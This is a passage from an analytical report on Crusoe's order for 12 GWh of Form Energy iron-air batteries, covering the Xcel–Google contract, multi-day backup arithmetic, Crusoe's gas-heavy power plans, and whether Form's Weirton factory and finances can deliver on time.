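Frenzel expects the agreement to save Xcel's other Minnesota customers about $1.5 billion over 15 years, or roughly 2 percent a year on residential bills. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, disputes that customers are protected. His office warned in *Attorney General Ellison’s office raises concerns about energy costs and transparency* (2026) that they could face billions of dollars in costs.

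Ellison is concerned that Xcel's other customers could bear higher costs after Google's 15-year contract ends, and the risk would be greater if Google left early, according to MPR News' *Ellison* (2026). For example, if the batteries cost $1 billion and Xcel recovered that sum evenly over a 20-year life, $250 million would still have to be recovered after 15 years. Xcel may recover the money faster under the contract, or Google may renew it, but Xcel has redacted almost all of the dollar amounts.

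Xcel told MPR News that it disagrees and that large users must cover their own costs. When Google and Xcel announced the project, Spector wrote that Xcel's customers would not have to pay if the batteries didn't work as advertised. Ellison's filing makes that less certain, at least for costs that continue after the contract ends.

#### Approval and schedule

Xcel filed the agreement on April 14, 2026, according to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Data centers*. The commission can approve, modify or reject it, and had not ruled when Ellison's office filed its comments on October 1. Some of the terms may never become public, because in June Xcel filed an amendment to the contract and asked the commission to keep all of it secret (Xcel Energy, 2026).

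Form expects to start delivering the batteries in 2028, a year after Crusoe's first deliveries are due. Xcel plans to bring the clean energy projects online in phases from 2028 to 2031.

### Two lulls in two weeks

Suppose Crusoe installed its whole order at one 100 MW data center building that normally runs on wind and solar power. If wind and solar then produced nothing for five days, the 12 GWh would be just enough to power the building. A four-hour battery with the same 120 MW power rating would run out in less than five hours.

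Now suppose that a second five-day lull begins ten days after the first one ends. The energy available for it depends on how much spare electricity the site has in between. At 40 percent round-trip efficiency:

| Charging between the lulls | Energy available | Time at 100 MW | Part of second lull not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 MW, 24 hours a day | 11,520 MWh | 115 hours | 5 hours |
| 120 MW, 12 hours a day | 5,760 MWh | 58 hours | 62 hours |
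| 120 MW, 6 hours a day | 2,880 MWh | 29 hours | 91 hours |
| 480 MW, 6 hours a day | 11,520 MWh | 115 hours | 5 hours |

The result in the first row depends on a supply of 220 MW around the clock for ten days, 100 MW for the building and 120 MW for the batteries. To supply that, a wind farm averaging 45 percent of its maximum output would need a capacity of about 490 MW and very steady wind. A 222 MW wind farm would generate as much electricity in a year as the building uses, but in ten days of average wind it would have nothing left to charge the batteries.

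The last row assumes the faster charging rate that Form's test module seems capable of. Charging at that rate while running the building would require 580 MW for six hours a day.

If the iron-air batteries were 60 percent efficient, charging for 12 hours a day would store enough energy for 86 hours instead of 58. Lithium-ion batteries with the same 12 GWh capacity and 90 percent efficiency could recharge fully with an average of 56 MW of spare power, but they would cost about $2.6 billion.

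Wind and solar output rarely falls to zero during a lull. If they still supplied 20 MW, the batteries would have to deliver only 80 MW and would end the first lull a fifth full. After ten days of charging for 12 hours a day, they would hold 8,160 MWh, enough to supply 80 MW for 102 of the next 120 hours.

Crusoe could also ask its customers to use less power. Norris and colleagues note that some AI work, particularly training models, can wait or move to another site. If the data center ran at half power, the 5,760 MWh in the second row of the table would last 115 hours. But a customer that has paid for the computers may not agree to run them at half power for five days, and it would probably want a discount for agreeing in advance.

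Another source has to supply whatever power the batteries can't, up to 100 MW. In the example with 12 hours of charging a day, that source would run for only 62 hours but would still have to be large enough to power the whole building. The iron-air batteries would reduce fuel use and emissions, but the building would still need backup unless it had a much larger wind and solar supply or a bigger battery, or was willing to shut down.

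A planner can reduce the risk by choosing sites where long lulls seldom occur close together. That requires decades of local weather data, like the 20 years that Ziegler and colleagues used, because data from a few good years could easily leave out the worst sequence.

### Backing up a gas-powered site

If gas turbines provide the everyday power, the batteries need to cover only breakdowns, maintenance and interruptions in the fuel supply. If four 25 MW turbines powered the same 100 MW building and one failed, Crusoe's 12 GWh of batteries could replace it for 20 days, which should be enough for many repairs.

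A spare turbine would usually be cheaper, though. At the approximate gas peaker prices above, a 25 MW turbine would cost $25 million to $63 million, compared with about $83 million for 25 MW of iron-air batteries. The turbine could also run for as long as it had fuel.

The case for the batteries is stronger when the fuel supply fails, because a spare turbine on the same pipeline would stop with the others. The full 12 GWh could then run the building for five days. Stored diesel or liquefied gas could also do this, but it would need suitable generators and permits to run them. Cavness called emissions and permitting "a huge issue" for gas in Latitude Media's *Crusoe embraces storage via deals with Form Energy and Redwood Materials*. Batteries might therefore also help at a site where regulators limit the hours that backup generators can run.

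Recharging the batteries with gas power would be slow unless the site had plenty of spare capacity. With 20 MW to spare, a full charge, which takes 30 GWh, would last about 62 days. The batteries would also waste more than half of that electricity. The waste would matter little if Crusoe needed them only once every few years, but it makes them a poor choice for smoothing a gas plant's output from day to day.

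## How Crusoe powers its data centers now

Where Crusoe has to supply its own electricity, it relies mainly on gas, so it is more likely to pair its iron-air batteries with gas plants than with wind and solar farms. Latitude Media reported in March 2026 that Crusoe had lined up 5 GW of gas turbines by about 2024, before they became scarce. That is about 42 times the power of its order from Form. Cavness said onstage that turbines were the quickest way to power very large data centers because the supply chains for turbines and gas were mature.

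### From flared gas to Abilene

Crusoe started out mining bitcoin with gas that oil producers would otherwise have flared, or burned on site. That business grew to more than 425 computing modules and 250 MW, according to the research firm Sacra. Crusoe announced in October 2025 that it had sold its bitcoin operations to the financial company NYDIG to concentrate on AI (Crusoe, 2025).

Abilene first attracted Crusoe for a similar reason. West Texas had more wind power than the grid could use, Cavness said, so some wind farms had to cut their output and prices sometimes fell below zero. Construction began in June 2024. Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, are funding the 1.2 GW campus through a $15 billion joint venture, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. Husch Blackwell expected the last six of the eight buildings to have power by mid-2026,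 but Crusoe (2026) still listed all six as under construction that June.

In March 2026, three days after the Form deal, Crusoe (2026) announced a second Abilene campus, rated at 900 MW, with two buildings for Microsoft and its own 900 MW power plant. The gas plant at the older campus can produce only 350 MW, according to Fortune (2026), or 29 percent of what that campus will need. The difference illustrates Cavness's point at the conference that week that sites with spare grid power have become rarer and that Crusoe increasingly has to bring "more or all of the power".

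Sacra gives mid-2027 as the target for the first Microsoft building, the same year Form is due to start deliveries. Crusoe has not said the two projects are connected. If it put all of Form's batteries there, they could supply 13 percent of the campus's power, enough to cover for one or two broken turbines but not for a failure of the whole plant.

Crusoe has kept buying gas equipment since March. In June it signed a contract with Bergen Engines for 438 MW of gas engines and a letter of intent for another 310 MW, according to Power Online's *Bergen Engines Signs Approx. 750MW U.S. Power Agreement With Crusoe* (2026). The engines are to run around the clock. The contracted engines alone have more than three times the power of the Form order.

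### How much of the pipeline is real

Crusoe said in October 2025 that its power pipeline was over 45 GW, and Latitude Media reported the same figure in March 2026. By June, the company was saying its pipeline was over 40 GW.

| Crusoe's plans | Size | Form's 120 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, as of March 2026 | Over 45 GW | Under 0.27% |
| Pipeline, as of June 2026 | Over 40 GW | Under 0.3% |
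| Gas turbines lined up | 5 GW | 2.4% |
| Microsoft campus, Abilene | 900 MW | 13% |

The pipeline may have shrunk by less than 5 GW, because the October and June figures may use different definitions. The June figure covers sites with contracts, sites where Crusoe is negotiating with a tenant, and sites in advanced development. Contracts covered only 4.9 GW in June, about an eighth of the total, so most of the pipeline is capacity Crusoe hopes to build.

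Crusoe's planned sites can easily drop out, as one in Wyoming did. Crusoe was developing a 1.8 GW campus near Cheyenne with the pipeline company Tallgrass. The campus was planned to have fifteen times the power of the Form order. In June, Crusoe said it had paused construction at its customer's request, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Collins (2026), in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*, reported that the pause came after Crusoe had failed to win customers, including Google.

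The arrangement is different at a newer project in Childress, Texas, where Crusoe's partner Lancium owns the land and will build the power infrastructure, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe и Lancium построят в Техасе очередной гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД* (2026). So Lancium might have a say in whether any of Form's batteries go there.

### Bringing your own capacity

A large new power user usually has to wait while the grid operator studies its effect on the network and the utility builds the necessary lines and substations. By the end of 2025, developers had asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, to connect more than 200 GW of large loads, over twice the state's record demand. Many of those projects will never be built, but their requests still lengthen the queue. A developer that supplies its own power can start before the grid upgrades are finished, or may need fewer of them.

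Political pressure is another reason to do it. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the new power supply their data centers need, and to pay for it and the related grid upgrades whether or not they use the electricity. The pledge is voluntary and has no penalty for breaking it.

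Crusoe was not one of those seven companies, but it builds data centers for Microsoft and Oracle, and OpenAI uses the Oracle campus. Cavness told Axios that the Form deal partly reflected President Trump's pressure on tech companies to keep the AI buildout from raising other people's electricity costs. A customer that has signed the pledge may pay more for a campus with its own power supply, so the pledge could help sell batteries even if no one enforces it.

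A Texas law passed in 2025 requires users of 75 MW or more that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. A campus with its own power supply could keep running. During the winter storm of February 2021, forced power cuts in Texas lasted nearly three days, too long for a four-hour battery but not for Form's. Gas supplies also failed in that storm, so a Texas campus with gas turbines would have a reason to want batteries as well.

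Texas has also been changing how it handles the queue. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that power companies have endorsed an ERCOT framework for studying connection requests in batches. By August, a growing group of operators, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, had committed to standards backed by Governor Greg Abbott.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered PJM in December 2025 to write rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant. The rules must include options for users that want to reserve grid service for only part of their demand, which rewards developers that supply the rest themselves.

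Form's batteries can help with capacity under such rules, but they don't generate energy. At 40 percent efficiency and 25 full cycles a year, Crusoe's batteries would return 300 GWh and lose 450 GWh, a loss equal to about half the yearly consumption of a 100 MW building. If Crusoe charged them from the grid, it would draw more grid electricity over the year but less during shortages. To leave other customers no worse off, it would also have to add generation or charge only when the grid had power to spare.

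### The pollution that comes with it

Critics object that data center developers who supply their own power usually do so by burning gas. Baddour (2026), in *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*, reported that a handful of very large projects in the state would emit over 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about as much as a mid-sized industrialized country. Gas plants also pollute the air nearby. According to Fortune (2026), xAI has faced several lawsuits over its turbines in Memphis, which opponents say have worsened the air in historically Black neighborhoods.

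Those examples involve other companies, but Crusoe's gas plans are large enough to face the same objection. If its 5 GW of turbines ran constantly and emitted 0.45 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a typical figure for a mix of gas plants, they would emit about 20 million tonnes a year. Some will probably run less, especially at campuses that also have a grid connection.

The gas company Williams, which builds off-grid plants for data centers, replied to critics that its turbines are efficient and have advanced emissions controls. A spokesperson told Fortune that batteries also make gas plants cleaner by smoothing swings in demand and reducing start-ups, when emissions are highest. Cavness accepts more of the criticism, and told the March conference that he expects climate change to return as a political issue and that Crusoe plans to help develop low-carbon power. He listed geothermal,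 nuclear, renewables with storage, and computing in orbit as possibilities.

Williams's argument works for fast, efficient batteries but not for iron-air batteries charged with gas power, which at 40 percent efficiency need 2.5 megawatt-hours of charging for each megawatt-hour they deliver. At the emission rate above, each delivered megawatt-hour would emit about 1.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than one from a typical coal plant. Crusoe's order will reduce emissions only if the batteries charge mostly on wind and solar power, or if they replace something worse, such as old diesel generators, in rare emergencies.

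### Used car batteries in Nevada

Crusoe already has one site that runs AI computers on solar power and battery storage. It is on the campus of Redwood Materials, a battery recycling company near Reno, Nevada. Redwood tests battery packs from old electric cars and wires those that still work into a large stationary battery. In June 2025 Crusoe installed four of its Spark modules there. These are small data centers that it builds in a factory and moves by truck.

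The first installation used about 1 MW, and at launch Redwood gave the battery's size as 12 MW and 63 MWh. The battery could therefore run the modules for about 63 hours without sun, making it a multi-day battery in practice, though it consists of ordinary lithium-ion packs. Rahn, the Penn State engineer, described this approach. Used packs may make it cheaper, and Redwood told Latitude Media that the system costs less than anything else on the market for powering data centers.

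After about nine months, Redwood reported that the solar panels and batteries had operated 99.2 percent of the time. With grid power as backup, the data centers reached 99.9 percent, a Crusoe spokesperson told Spector. The percentages look close, but they are far apart when converted to hours:

| Availability | Time without power or service per year |
|---|---|
| 99.2% (solar and batteries alone) | 70 hours |
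| 99.9% (with grid backup) | 9 hours |
| 99.98% (advertised for Crusoe's cloud service) | Under 2 hours |

The cloud figure comes from Crusoe's October 2025 announcement. Customers who expect that level of service would not accept solar panels and batteries alone, even in one of the sunniest parts of the country and with more than two days of storage. The companies have not published how many of the lost hours were due to cloudy weather and how many to equipment faults. A bigger battery would reduce the hours lost to weather, but reducing those lost to faults would require better or spare equipment.

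In March 2026 Crusoe and Redwood announced 20 more modules on the same microgrid, for nearly seven times the original computing capacity. If power demand rises in proportion, to about 7 MW, the same 63 MWh of battery storage will last only nine hours, which is long enough for a summer night but not for a winter storm. Unless Redwood adds panels and batteries, the expanded site will depend more on the grid, and its first nine months won't be a good guide to its later reliability.

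The Nevada site shows that AI computers can run mostly on stored solar power and that Crusoe was satisfied enough to expand. It provides no evidence about iron-air batteries, and even after the expansion it will need less than a tenth as much power as one Abilene building. Redwood told Spector that its pack design had passed tests by the safety laboratory UL Solutions, in which a burning pack did not set fire to the packs next to it.

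Small sites could also suit Form's batteries. Dina reported that Crusoe's plant outside Denver will eventually make up to 1 GW of Spark modules a year for places that have spare power. Running an AI model for users takes far fewer chips than training one, so the sites can be small. In July, the storage company Energy Vault began building a campus for the modules in Snyder, Texas, according to POWER Magazine's *Energy Vault Breaks Ground on AI Campus in Texas* (2026). About 6 percent of the Form order could power a 7 MW site at full load for 100 hours, and a failure there would affect far fewer customers than one at Abilene.

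### Fast batteries for second-by-second swings

In July 2026 Crusoe agreed to deploy 5 GW of battery systems from ON.energy, an American supplier, at several large campuses, to address a problem that iron-air batteries can't solve. The first systems are due to start operating in 2026 and the rest in 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Crusoe on Partnership With ON.energy to Power AI infrastructure* (2026).

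When a company trains an AI model, thousands of chips compute at the same time, pause together to exchange results, and then compute again. The campus's power demand therefore rises and falls in bursts, as Energy-Storage.news' *ON.energy and Crusoe partner on UPS technology for US data centres* describes. In announcing the deal, Crusoe (2026) warned that these swings can spread into the transmission network and strain its equipment. The research firm SemiAnalysis has argued that a gigawatt-scale training site could trigger a blackout.

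One way to reduce the swings is to set a minimum for the chips' power use during the pauses. Crusoe objects that this uses electricity without doing any computing and still leaves some fluctuation. A battery can instead absorb power during each pause and return it during the next burst.

That takes a lot of power but very little energy. Suppose a 100 MW building drops to 50 MW for one second:

50 MW × 1 second ÷ 3,600 seconds per hour = 0.014 MWh, or 14 kWh

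Two of Form's cells could store that much. But each cell delivers only about 94 watts, so supplying 50 MW, even for a second, would take more than 500,000 cells, or over 40 percent of Crusoe's order.

Energy losses would also make iron-air a poor choice. If the building spent half its time at 100 MW and half at 50 MW, a battery that evened out the demand would deliver an average of 12.5 MW. At 40 percent efficiency it would waste about 19 MW, compared with 1.4 MW at the 90 percent typical of lithium-ion. The air electrode's reactions are also slow and might not keep up with the changes in demand.

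ON.energy's system is an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A conventional UPS provides backup power during an outage, but ON.energy's also runs continuously because it sits between the data center and its power source. It consists of a battery, two power converters and a transformer, according to Latitude Media. The battery absorbs swings in the data center's demand, so the load on the grid stays steady. In its slides for ERCOT, ON.energy (2026) argued that a battery connected alongside the load can only react after a disturbance has begun. The company has an interest in that comparison, and xAI chose Tesla's Megapack batteries for the same problem in Memphis.

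Because the systems sit in the middle, all of the campus's electricity has to pass through their converters, which lose some of it. Assuming a 3 percent loss, 5 GW of systems at full load would waste 150 MW, more than all of Crusoe's iron-air batteries can deliver. A fault could also interrupt the supply, so ON.energy offers designs with spare units.

ON.energy's system also protects the grid from sudden disconnections. When a fault makes the voltage dip, many data centers switch to their own backup, and the grid can lose a large amount of demand at once. ERCOT has proposed that large users stay connected through short dips, and Latham & Watkins says the system meets the proposed standard.

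The ON.energy deal could weaken the case for using Form's batteries to cover the hours when the grid is short of power, the role Cavness gave them in March. ON.energy's slides list cutting demand at peak times among the system's uses, and Latham & Watkins says it can power a whole campus "for extended durations", but neither gives a number of hours. At a curtailment rate of 0.25 percent, the Duke University estimates put the average event at only 0.44 MWh per megawatt of demand, or less than half an hour at full power. If ON.energy's batteries hold that much, Crusoe could cover most short events with equipment it is already installing. Form's batteries would then be useful mainly in emergencies too long for fast batteries to cover.

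### Crusoe's ability to pay

Crusoe can afford the order. At the price implied by the Google project, 12 GWh would cost $400 million, about a tenth of the $3.9 billion Crusoe raised in September 2026. Atreides Management, Mubadala Capital and Valor Equity Partners led that round, which tripled the company's valuation from about $10 billion eleven months earlier. Crusoe has raised $6.52 billion from investors since 2018, according to *Crusoe IPO*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private shares.

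Crusoe also has contracts for future business, which it told investors in September were worth more than $140 billion in total. One of them, with the trading firm Jane Street, is worth roughly $13 billion over five years, according to *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation* (2026). Crusoe will receive this money over many years, and only if it finishes the data centers and keeps them running. Meanwhile, it has to spend heavily on buildings, chips and turbines.

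Crusoe covers much of that spending with outside capital, such as the Abilene joint venture and a $700 million facility from Neuberger Specialty Finance for power-generation equipment. Lenders usually want equipment with an operating record, which Form's batteries don't have yet. Crusoe may therefore have to pay for the first ones itself or persuade a customer to pay.

Axios reported in March that Crusoe would probably go public in 2026, and later reported that the company had met bankers from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Crusoe had not filed for a public offering by late October, according to Forge. Form also hopes to list its shares, and its filing would probably reveal more about the agreement than Crusoe's, because a $400 million purchase is small for Crusoe, while Form would have to tell investors how firmly one of its largest customers had committed to buy.

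## Whether the factory can fill the order

In October 2026, Form's factory could make about 2 GWh of batteries a year. At that rate, Crusoe's 12 GWh would take six years, and Form has promised its customers more than 80 GWh in all. Form could make a first shipment to Crusoe in 2027 without adding capacity, but it would need more capacity to finish the order this decade. It plans to reach 25 times its October output by 2028.

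### How Weirton makes a battery

Form picked Weirton in December 2022 from about 500 candidate sites in 16 states, broke ground in May 2023 and opened the factory in September 2024, according to the Herald-Star's *Form is energizing a growing number of projects* (2026). Soufiane Halily, who ran the construction after six years of building factories for Tesla, said in The Allegheny Front's *Form Energy to begin manufacturing iron air batteries in Weirton* that his team was designing the battery, the production equipment and the building at the same time. This accounts for part of the speed, but a late change to the battery can mean replacing new machines.

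In October 2025, Form's electrode production was highly automated and its cell and module assembly was "semi-automated", Jaramillo told Latitude Media. Workers assembled the complete systems without automation.

Each electrode goes through roughly 100 steps that Form has to define and control separately. Small error rates add up quickly over that many steps. If a fault at any step ruined the electrode and each step went right 99.9 percent of the time, about 90 percent of electrodes would be usable:

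0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If making an electrode took 100 steps and each step succeeded 99 percent of the time, only 37 percent of the electrodes would be usable. Form has not published its yields, and it can probably correct some faults without scrapping the electrode.

Between January and October 2025 the factory made about 100,000 electrodes, or about 100 km of material. Jaramillo thought Form needed to make about that many before it could say definitively that it could make them. Each cell needs at least two electrodes, so these were enough for at most 50,000 cells, which would store about 500 MWh if each held as much as a cell in the second California module. Crusoe's 1.2 million cells will need at least 2.4 million electrodes, 24 times that number.

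Assembling the complete systems could be just as hard to speed up. The factory has to finish about two enclosures a day to produce 2 GWh a year, but at the planned 50 GWh it would have to finish about 45 enclosures and more than 13,000 cells a day. Workers can assemble two enclosures a day by hand, but the 750 Form plans to employ probably couldn't assemble 45 that way.

### The second-generation battery

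Form has designed a new version of the battery that machines can build faster. The electrochemistry stays the same, and the main change is in how the cell is assembled, Jaramillo said in Latitude Media's *Is Form ready for the public market* (2026). Form also expects the new version to cost less and be more reliable. The company was already building prototypes in October 2025 and planned to deliver the redesigned batteries in 2026, according to S&P Global's *Investor eyes 'critical moment' for solar, storage, geothermal breakthroughs* (2025). Xcel's two 10 MW plants and the 85 MW plant in Maine were to use the new version.

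Crusoe's batteries will therefore almost certainly be second-generation, while the Cambridge pilot uses first-generation ones. A year of operation at Cambridge would still be good evidence about the chemistry, but weaker evidence about leaks, poor electrical contacts and other faults that depend on assembly.

The change also slows the expansion at first. Jaramillo said Form should get the new process right before scaling it, and that the company would not be "overzealous" about production in 2026 and 2027. This is sensible because a fault costs far less to fix after 100 enclosures than after 4,000, but it pushes most of the planned growth into 2028.

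### What the capacity figures mean

Form and the press have described the factory's capacity in several ways:

| Date of statement | Current capacity | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Trial production | At least 500 MW a year by 2028 |
| October 2025 | Not given | 500 MW, or 50 GWh, by about 2028 |
| March 2026 | 15 MW, rising to 50 MW "in a few months" | 500 MW a year by 2028 |
| October 2026 | 2 GWh a year, equal to 20 MW | Not given |

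The 2024 target comes from a Form press release that the Pittsburgh Technology Council republished. The March figures of 15 and 50 MW come from Spector, who did not say what period they cover. The October figure comes from *Form Energy scales iron batteries for multiday grid storage* (Epium, 2026), which summarizes the MIT Technology Review article.

The 15 and 50 MW figures are almost certainly annual rates. If they were monthly, the factory could already have made 180 MW a year in March, nine times the 20 MW reported in October, and the expansion would have raised that to 600 MW a year, above the 2028 target. As annual rates, they fall on either side of the October figure.

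If that reading is right, the factory's capacity was apparently still 20 MW seven months after Jaramillo said he expected it to reach 50 MW within "a few months". The magazine may have used an older number, or Form may have been partway through installing equipment. Otherwise, the first step of the expansion was already late.

Form has missed production dates before. In early 2024 it planned to start manufacturing that spring. During trial production later that year, Jaramillo said deliveries would begin at the start of 2025, according to *Senator Capito tours reinvigorated Form Energy site, forecasts regional uplift*, from the senator's office. The first batteries went to Minnesota in October 2025, about nine months after the date Jaramillo gave. Form has kept its 2028 target of 500 MW, so it now has less time to reach it.

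The building is less of a constraint. Form plans to expand it from 550,000 to more than a million square feet by 2028, and Jaramillo believes the company can get more output from each square foot than it first planned. In October 2025 Form was also considering producing thousands of megawatts a year by the end of the decade, but had not committed any money to that.

### An order book of 80 GWh

Form had about 200 MW under contract in October 2025, according to Latitude Media, or 250 MW, according to S&P Global. At 100 hours of storage, that is 20 to 25 GWh. By August 2026 the company was reporting 80 GWh under contract. The two starting figures would explain why the National Association of Manufacturers says the order book more than tripled, while it quadrupled based on the numbers in Bonner.

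Form has publicly named customers for only about 57 GWh of the total:

| Customer or project | Energy |
|---|---|
| Google data center, through Xcel | 30 GWh |
| Crusoe | 12 GWh |
| Maine | 8.5 GWh |
| Seven smaller US utility projects | 5.3 GWh |
| FuturEnergy Ireland | 1 GWh |
| Customers Form has not named | At least 23 GWh |

The US projects in the table, excluding Crusoe's, add up to the 44 GWh that Form Energy showed Minnesota's legislators in March. More than a quarter of the order book therefore belongs to customers whose sites, dates and commitments are unknown. Jaramillo mentioned unannounced projects early in 2026, and some may be ahead of Crusoe's in the queue.

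The Maine project, the largest of the early ones, also depends on federal support. Form won $147 million for it in 2024, according to Canary Media's *Form Energy raises $405M for its 100-hour iron-air batteries*. In August 2026, Latitude Media's *What's behind Form Energy's down round* reported that Form's promised federal funding had stayed on track. This seems to conflict with the reported loss of $70 million for Xcel's two plants, unless the article was referring only to awards made directly to Form.

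At October's rate of 2 GWh a year, the factory would need 40 years to fill the order book. It would need 16 years at 5 GWh a year, the equivalent of 50 MW, and less than two at 50 GWh a year. Orders will grow and shrink in the meantime, but 5 GWh a year would be too little even after any plausible cancellation.

### Two schedules for Crusoe's 120 MW

Form has not published a year-by-year production plan, so the schedule below fills in the years between the known figures. It assumes output of 20 MW in 2026, 50 MW in 2027, 275 MW in 2028 and 500 MW in 2029. The 2028 figure is halfway between those for 2027 and 2029, because a factory that reaches its full rate partway through a year produces less than its full annual output that year.

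It also assumes that Form first supplies the six smaller utility projects after Cambridge, about 52 MW in total, delivers Google's 300 MW in four equal parts from 2028 to 2031, in line with Xcel's phases, and supplies Crusoe before any remaining customers. The Cambridge pilot is left out because Form finished and shipped it in 2025, according to the Herald-Star. All figures are in megawatts.

| Planned ramp | Factory output | Smaller utility projects | Google | Crusoe | Left for others |
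|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027 | 50 | 32 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 2028 | 275 | 0 | 75 | 102 | 98 |
| 2029 | 500 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 425 |

On this schedule Crusoe gets 18 MW in 2027 and the rest by the end of 2028. The result depends heavily on output in 2028. If the factory made only 150 MW that year, Crusoe would get 75 MW after Google's share and wait until 2029 for the last 27 MW.

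Now suppose everything after 2026 happens a year later, and Form divides what is left in 2028 evenly between Google and Crusoe:

| One-year delay | Factory output | Smaller utility projects | Google | Crusoe | Left for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 50 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| 2029 | 275 | 0 | 131 | 101 | 43 |
| 2030 | 500 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 425 |

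Form could still make a first delivery to Crusoe in 2027 by delaying a utility's order. The main conflict would come in 2028, when even the factory's entire output would fall short of the 75 MW in Google's first phase. Google's project is two and a half times the size of Crusoe's and has an approval process and a schedule that regulators can see, so Form would have strong reasons to favor it if the contract with Crusoe allows.

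Both tables assume that Form fills Crusoe's order before those of Maine and all the unnamed customers, which makes Crusoe's delivery dates earlier. If Form filled those other orders first, a total of 317 MW, Crusoe's last batteries would arrive around the middle of 2029 on the planned ramp and in August 2030 with the delay. The final delivery will therefore probably fall between late 2028 and 2030. Form's production record makes the later half of that range more likely, and installation would add more months.

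In the worst case, which neither schedule covers, the second-generation process doesn't work at high speed, so the factory stays near 50 MW a year. Crusoe's order would then take 2.4 years to fill even if Form had no other customers.

Crusoe also needs land for the batteries. They take up an acre for every two to three megawatts, according to Epium, so the full order would cover 40 to 60 acres. That is little land for a gigawatt campus in West Texas, but it could rule out some smaller sites.

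### Paying for the expansion

Form raised $750 million in August 2026, in a round led by the investment manager T. Rowe Price. In January, Axios had reported a target of up to $500 million. There was some demand for the shares despite the lower valuation, as the venture capital firm Sequoia doubled its initial offer of $50 million.

In September Form added a $270 million credit facility that it can expand to $1 billion (Benzinga, 2026, *Form Energy closes $270M credit facility to scale iron-air battery production*). Part of it is an advance on the federal manufacturing tax credit, which at $45 per kWh would come to $90 million a year at October's capacity. This suits a growing manufacturer, which has to pay for materials and labor long before its customers pay. But a production delay would reduce the tax credit and therefore how much Form can borrow.

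The new money looks sufficient for the next stage of the factory. Form says it will invest up to $760 million in Weirton in total, some of which it has already spent, and West Virginia offered incentives worth about $290 million. How much Form will lose in the meantime is uncertain. In 2024 it told potential investors that its previous round would put it on a path to break-even, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). That round closed at $405 million, and less than two years later Form needed nearly twice that amount.

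Form planned to raise its next large sum through a stock market listing. In June 2026 it picked JPMorgan and Jefferies to run the listing, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. By October it had postponed the listing to 2027 because it was struggling to attract investors, according to Neuhauser (2026) in *Scoop*. Neuhauser's source said softening markets would not support the valuation. The delay need not affect Crusoe's first deliveries, which the August money can cover. A longer delay could hold up the growth Form needs in 2028.

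### What the lower valuation can and cannot tell

Form was valued at roughly $3 billion in October 2024 and $1.75 billion in August 2026. Both figures are "pre-money", so they exclude the money raised in each round. The 2024 round added $405 million, bringing the company's value to about $3.4 billion. It is fairer to compare the $1.75 billion with that figure, which shows that existing shares lost about half their value.

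The new investors got about 30 percent of the company for $750 million:

$750 million ÷ ($1,750 million + $750 million) = 30%

In 2024, $405 million bought only about 12 percent. The new shares are also preferred stock, according to Davis Polk's *Form Energy $750 million Series G financing*. Preferred shareholders usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or closed. Headline valuations are calculated by pricing every share like the newest ones, despite that advantage, so Form's ordinary shares may be worth less than $1.75 billion implies.

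An unnamed investor in the round told Latitude Media that the fall reflected the market, not a loss of faith in iron-air batteries. The investor argued that money for clean technology was more plentiful in 2024 and that much of it has since moved to AI companies. The investor cited Bloom Energy, a fuel-cell maker whose shares fell from as much as $350 to around $200 during 2026 even as its sales prospects improved. The investor had just bought into Form and had reason to defend the purchase, but Bloom's share price is public and supports the argument.

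Market conditions probably don't fully explain the valuation. At the Google price of $33 per kWh, 80 GWh of orders would bring in about $2.6 billion, close to the $2.5 billion at which investors valued the whole company after the round. Investors would probably have paid more for a company whose order book had quadrupled if they had regarded the orders as certain and profitable and expected many more to follow.

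We can't tell from the valuation which risk worried the investors, because doubts about manufacturing costs, efficiency, cancellations or the next fundraising would all lower it. These investors could presumably ask for the test data and costs that Form doesn't publish, and they still invested $750 million. Their investment is moderate evidence against a serious hidden defect, and much weaker evidence that the factory will reach 500 MW on time.

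### What happened to similar orders

Energy-Storage.News warned about large supply agreements that were followed by no further news, but it did not name the companies involved. Three agreements from 2020 and 2021 fit that description.

The closest match is ESS Tech, an Oregon company that makes iron flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of dissolved iron salts. In September 2021 it announced an agreement to supply SB Energy, a renewable energy developer backed by SoftBank, with 2 GWh of batteries through 2026. SB Energy was a shareholder in ESS. A year later ESS announced a second agreement, for up to 2 GWh, with the Sacramento Municipal Utility District.

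ESS's revenue from all customers between 2022 and 2024 was about $15 million. Even if all of it had come from SB Energy, at a low price of $100 per kWh, ESS would have delivered only 150 MWh, or 7 percent of the agreement. ESS had a factory and customers, but its batteries cost much more to make than it could charge for them. In 2025 it nearly shut down before new financing allowed it to continue operating.

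Ambri, a spinoff from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a high-temperature battery with calcium and antimony electrodes. In November 2020 it agreed to supply at least 250 MWh of batteries to TerraScale, which was planning a data center development near Reno, Nevada. There is no public evidence that Ambri delivered any of them. The company had not opened a commercial-scale factory when it ran out of money and filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. The order also depended on TerraScale, which still had to build the campus where the batteries would be used.

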